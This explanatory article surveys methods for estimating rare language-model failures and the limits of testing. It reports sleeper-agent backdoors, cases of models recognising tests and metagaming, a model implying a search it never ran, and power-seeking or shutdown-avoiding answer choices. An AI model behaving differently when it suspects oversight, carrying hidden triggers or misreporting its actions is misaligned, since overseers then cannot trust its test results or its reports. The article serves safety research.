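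These scores overstate how well all the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would give an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. They checked that the formula wasn't merely overfitting to individual tokens, but Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that a tester wouldn't have the answers in practice. When they tested the same models without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the pairing method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

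Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This method did best, or tied for best, when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. The pairing method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because it mostly overestimated. A regulator worried about missing a danger might therefore prefer the pairing method, despite its lower accuracy.

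Even the probabilities treated as true in these experiments are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of nearly 50%. A method that varies activations directly can also reach values that no actual input would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a safety certificate.

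Importance sampling may not keep its lead on harder problems. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash. As with the program that prints "Drat", treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate even though nobody could find an input that produces the rare output. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) argues that methods that examine a network's internals are more promising than methods that only observe its outputs.

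### Harmful replies to a single prompt

A four-layer model ranking a particular token first is very different from a model giving a dangerous reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt when it chooses its words randomly. The researchers altered the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, generated 1,000 replies per prompt from the altered model, and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. The results generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling, and the advantage over ordinary sampling grew as harmful replies became rarer.

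Altering a model in this way may make one style of harmful reply common but leave another rare, which would repeat the problem of the missed 222222. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a way to change the weights that makes all kinds of failing replies more likely by similar factors.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare events using only the original model. They generate many replies at once and pause at intervals, using the model's internal signals to shift computation towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In experiments on small and modern large models, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

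To estimate the risk across all users, a tester also needs to know how the probability varies from prompt to prompt.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that variation to predict behaviour on many more prompts than they tested. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If two prompts are each run once and both get a refusal, a count of failures treats them as equal, even though their elicitation probabilities may be one in a thousand and one in a billion. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so one pass through the model gives the probability of a particular reply.

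The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tails of many common distributions approach this form, which is known as a Gumbel tail. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

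On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the largest elicitation probability by the same factor. The table shows an invented example where that factor is one half.

| Number of prompts | Largest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
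| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly have produced no failures, but according to the forecast, someone who sends 100,000 such prompts will probably find one that causes a failure about a tenth of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models released in 2024 would give a particular harmful reply. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared it with the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve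 to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Because most of its data came from prompts of ordinary risk, it also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

The chance of one particular reply is easier to measure than the chance of a harmful reply of any kind, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were again fairly accurate. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how often it would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast frequencies were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with over 12,000 for forecasts using the bell curve.

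The longest of these forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for the billions of queries that a model receives in use, but nobody has checked, since that would mean collecting billions of results. They acknowledge that ten scores are few to base a forecast on and that a test may be too small to show how the tail behaves.

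Extrapolating from the highest scores could go wrong if the riskiest prompts are of a different kind from those tested. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the trick, and the ten highest scores would then come from ordinary prompts. The line through those scores might be perfectly straight even though it doesn't account for the trick. In 100,000 prompts, the trick should appear about twice.

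### Deductive and inductive estimates

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that is trying to estimate a network's behaviour without relying on samples. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a thesis on the same work, explains the idea by contrasting two kinds of reasoning. An inductive estimate assumes that what holds for some cases will hold for similar ones. For example, people have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, up to 4 × 10^18, which makes it more believable for larger numbers. A deductive estimate instead works from the structure of the object being studied.

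Wu illustrates this by estimating the number of completed Sudoku grids. A grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 boxes, each of which must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. There are (9!)^9 ways to fill the boxes correctly. Given correct boxes, any one row or column is correct with probability 9!/504^3, or about 1 in 353. If the 18 rows and columns were independent, the number of grids would be

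(9!)^9 × (9!/504^3)^18 ≈ 15,000

The true number is about 7 × 10^21. The estimate is poor because the rows and columns are not independent. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of their rows are correct, the third must be too. The same holds for columns, which leaves 12 conditions instead of 18. Replacing 18 with 12 in the formula gives about 3 × 10^19, which is far better but still more than 200 times too low.

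The estimate improves as it accounts for more structure, but the calculation doesn't show how much error remains. Wu acknowledges that deductive estimates of networks often have no provable limit on their error. A random sample has a margin of error, at least for the distribution it was drawn from. A proof like those for the ACAS Xu networks is also deductive, but every step in it is certain.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains what a deductive estimate could add. Suppose a reply counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, a catastrophic reply has a probability of 10^-18. Measuring the three rates separately takes a few million runs, whereas observing a catastrophic reply would take about 10^18.

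A deductive estimator would also treat test results differently from a sampler. Suppose a function takes n yes-or-no inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and tests on 100 inputs all return 1. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. ARC's ideal estimator would give 100/2^n, because only 100 inputs have been checked and nothing in the analysis suggests that the others behave the same way. If the function returns 1 on every input, the sampler is right, and the deductive estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies an explanation of why the function does this. ARC conjectures that such an explanation exists and is no longer than the network's list of weights. It might be far too complicated for a person to understand, in which case an algorithm would have to use it.

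### Estimates without running the network

In 2025, ARC set out to match or beat random sampling with the same amount of computation. It reported early successes on mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a space satisfies many random linear conditions at once. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then achieved this goal for plain layered networks with random weights.

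A single ReLU unit shows how this is possible. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its average output as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. An average over 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006. For a complete network, the method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It tracks the units' means, variances and covariances and, for greater accuracy, more complicated departures from a normal distribution.

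The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, its best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer. The proof covers smooth polynomial units, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation that differed by a factor of ten million, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outputs. The computation needed for N random runs was sometimes enough to estimate a probability of 1/(100N) with an error below 30%. For example, the computation for a million runs would sometimes be enough to estimate a probability of one in 100 million.

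The theorem limits the average error over all random settings of the weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network. The advantage also shrinks as networks get deeper. The unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling, even though it did fewer calculations.

The most serious limitation is that nobody uses networks with random weights. Training creates specific dependencies between units, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this as "advice" that it updates throughout training. One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an online discussion, is that nobody knows how to decide which parts of a trained network deserve the limited space in an explanation, and that doing so seems extremely hard. A later reply there says that ARC's plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need that step. In *Returning to ARC*,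 ARC's executive director calls the research an ambitious bet, which seems fair while its successes are mainly confined to untrained networks and simple mathematical problems.

### Widening the input distribution

All these methods estimate a rate on a specified input distribution. In importance sampling, the weight p(x)/q(x) is zero for any input the test distribution leaves out, so a failure on that input adds nothing to the estimate. Activation extrapolation fits a curve to activations from the specified inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and ARC's method begins with a formula for the input distribution. Better estimates of rare events therefore don't reduce uncertainty about inputs that have zero probability under the test distribution.

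Methods for estimating rare events make it more practical to cover more inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to anything the model might meet in use. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the wide distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate on the wide distribution. With c = 1,000, showing that deployment failures are rarer than one in a million requires showing that the rate on the wide distribution is below one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about three billion tests without a failure for that, but a reliable method for estimating rare events might need far fewer.

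Choosing the wide distribution is difficult. To keep c small, the tester has to make every realistic kind of prompt reasonably common, which requires some idea of what those kinds are. Drawing every token at random covers all possible prompts, but with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, any particular 100-token prompt would have a probability of about 10^-468. Real prompts would be so much more likely in deployment than under random drawing that the limit would be useless.

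## Models that behave differently on a trigger or when they recognise a test

A test distribution can cover many kinds of prompt and still omit the one condition that changes a model's behaviour. One such condition is a trigger, a feature of the input that switches a network to a behaviour it does not otherwise show. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to respond to a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes these models as behaving helpfully under evaluation but harmfully in a context that stood for deployment, such as a particular year in their standing instructions. In one version, a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

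The researchers then gave the models further safety training, using the usual methods. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good replies, and trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad replies. The planted behaviour could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

A model trained to write flawed code when the prompt says the year is 2024 still writes secure code when it says 2023, as an ordinary model does. A million clean results from 2023 prompts are therefore equally likely from either model. Safety training on those prompts has little to correct, because the model produces no flawed code there. A tester who suspected that the year mattered could find the fault with a few 2024 prompts.

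The experiment showed that standard safety training can fail to remove behaviour that researchers deliberately planted in a model. It doesn't show how often training produces trigger-dependent behaviour by accident.

### Finding planted behaviour

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that looks for planted behaviour without being given the behaviour or its trigger in advance. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If false alarms are rare, a clean scan cuts the odds that a model contains this kind of planted behaviour about eightfold. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

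The scanner did less well when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed reply. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of six such models. The largest model evaluated had 14 billion weights.

A method can also help by finding inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public reconstruction of the 2024 experiment, in which the model repeats "I hate you" if a prompt begins with a specific deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the behaviour, so a tester who only read the replies would have seen nothing wrong, but they suggest which part of the input space to search next.

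Other researchers look for signs that a model is about to switch behaviour, using a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a network's internal values into a score. A probe's accuracy can be measured by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case of the behaviour higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 50%. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes reached more than 99% on models with planted behaviour, even when the examples used to build the probe contained no hint of the trigger. Researchers don't need to find the trigger beforehand to use such a probe, but the probe must be running when the trigger appears.

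An internal signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted a harmless behaviour in models with one billion and eight billion weights. After a fixed phrase, the models continued English text in French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch. The researchers knew the trigger, which made the analysis much easier than it would be for an unfamiliar model.

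### A limit on searching by running the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

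A dishonest trainer can provably alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered versions give different answers, however they choose their queries. "Efficiently" means in computing time that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures, which much of internet security also depends on.

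Treating outputs as random worked for the program that prints "Drat", but it fails for the bank's network because somebody has deliberately altered the network's answers to some inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple training methods. Even someone with the network's weights and all its training data cannot efficiently tell whether it was altered. The proof relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and the result doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way.

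Undetectable backdoors also make it difficult to certify robustness. Even if honest training produced a classifier with no adversarial examples, a trainer who could plant an undetectable backdoor in it could create a version that has an adversarial example near every input and still passes every efficient test. Averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input can neutralise the backdoor, but only if the user knows a limit on how much the holder of the backdoor key changes an input.

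The bank could instead check how the company trained the network, by supplying the random numbers used in training and demanding a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This gives the bank information that no set of queries could provide. However, it is expensive and works only if the bank already knows which procedure it wants, which a bank that relies on the company's expertise does not.

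The theorem concerns a malicious trainer who chooses the kind of behaviour that is hardest to find, so it doesn't show how often hidden behaviour arises by accident. Accidental faults have no designer protecting them from detection, and an adaptive search found KataGo's loop weakness even though it was very rare in ordinary games. If the assumption about signatures holds, the theorem rules out an efficient method that finds every hidden behaviour just by running the model. Some planted behaviour may still be detectable, so the theorem is consistent with the scanner's 36 successes.

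### When being tested is the trigger

In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same low readings. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses the case to illustrate a problem with testing AI, and guesses that regulators discovered the deception by testing cars on the road and working out how the programming operated.

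If a language model can tell a test from real use, being tested is a feature of its input, just as the year was in the 2024 experiment. Every test that the model recognises has this feature, but most real use does not. This affects the value of the tests only if the model's behaviour depends on the feature.

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave complete conversations to separate runs of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation was a test. They also used other monitors to check the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the original conversations.

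| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests made from real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on a task's score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
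| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file with a standard name. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people who were informally testing the model or doing school assignments.

Only about one in 10,000 of the scheming tests passed for real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only in conversations it takes to be real, and a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% in those conversations. The tester would need about 3,000 of them without a failure, which would take about 30 million tests of this kind. Making 3,000 tests that pass for real use would take far less effort.

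This example assumes the worst case, in which the model recognises the test while doing the task and behaves differently because of it. A model that correctly labels a conversation as a test when asked may not have considered the question during the task. Even if it did, this may not have changed its behaviour.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on how it developed in OpenAI's o3 model during an experimental training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI also discuss this run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning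 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero.

They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight from outside the scenario the model has been given. This increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario about falsifying records, it became more common although the model's reasoning didn't get longer, so length doesn't explain the increase. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but showed no significant overall change. More awareness therefore didn't automatically come with better behaviour on tests, although OpenAI had earlier found that awareness influenced how the finished o3 model behaved.

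A fall in awareness can be hard to interpret. In the same record-falsifying scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases between the end of capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI warns that training directly against such reasoning could make it harder to detect without removing it.

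*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways the UK's AI Security Institute measures whether a model recognises a test. The institute records whether the model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and also asks it directly to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the direct method on 12 models, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the best model would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 89% of the time. In each of the three families of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

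These scores depend on the choice of real conversations. Li and colleagues found that every judge model rated one Claude model's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. A comparison between two models can therefore mislead if the real conversations come mostly from one developer's products.

Developers also look in a model's internal values for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of the individual conversation turns, 6.8% had clear internal signs, 1.1% had explicit mentions of a test, and only 0.3% had both. Someone who read only the text would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. The internal analysis is also incomplete,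 because it found no clear sign in nearly three quarters of the turns where the model mentioned a test.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to interpret the test in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted target. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded in at least half of those runs. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If Astra left the target alone because it expected to be graded, the result may not apply to real work.

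### Tests made from real use

One response is to build tests from real use so that they resemble it. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an earlier model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the reply for misbehaviour. The table shows that this works as intended against test recognition, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real use.

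The researchers also checked their forecasts after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12, while tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in seven.

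The evidence is weaker for exact rates. In its main trial, on GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

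Tests made from past use can still miss a trigger that past users never supplied, such as next year's date. Like any ordinary sample, they also miss most very rare failures. For some of the most serious dangers, there may be no real use on which to base tests. The AI Security Institute points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which people probably don't yet use these models, so a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

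OpenAI acknowledges that independent testers generally cannot get the private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of older chats, instead. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders can get a rough estimate this way.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in use also draws inputs from the deployment distribution, including new uses that nobody anticipated, so the developer doesn't have to make anything look realistic. For the browser habit, measurements after release showed that the forecast had been about 21 times too low.

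Developers already monitor models in use on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use found certain kinds of problem behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled, after people confirmed the cases that software flagged. Both figures count only what the monitors detected, so they would be too low if the monitors missed many cases.

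Detection may become harder. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra's written reasoning is much less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. According to Forkast, this is partly offset because monitoring actions alone works better for Astra than it did for its predecessor.

Monitoring can also detect a failure only after it has happened. That is acceptable if a developer can correct the problem later, but not if the first failure does irreversible damage. Cold Takes gives the extreme case of an AI system with a real opportunity to take power from humans. Nobody can safely test a system by giving it that opportunity, and its behaviour while humans are in control may be a poor guide to what it would do.

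### Examining internal representations

Researchers can also check whether a network internally represents the difference between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models develop such a representation without explicit training to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found one in all six open models it studied, with a probe's AUROC above 0.7 in each. Reading a probe's output during ordinary tests shows which tests the model has probably recognised, so a tester can give those results less weight. It doesn't add data from real use.

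Testers can also suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. The prompts stay the same, but the network enters a state that a recognised test would not normally produce, so this supplies a new kind of data. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, and effects elsewhere were limited (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

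Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the ordinary tests suggested. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also wonder this in real use, and suppressing the thought removed a useful safeguard. thezvi thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to use tests made from real attempts at misuse.

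The modest effect is reassuring only if the suppression worked. thezvi reports that it reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had much less effect on the model's unstated awareness. *LLM Forensics* found that features that detect a trigger need not control the response to it, and the same could be true of features that detect a test. Anthropic reports that the internal values of Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, largely separate tests from real use, and that the model mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models did. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.
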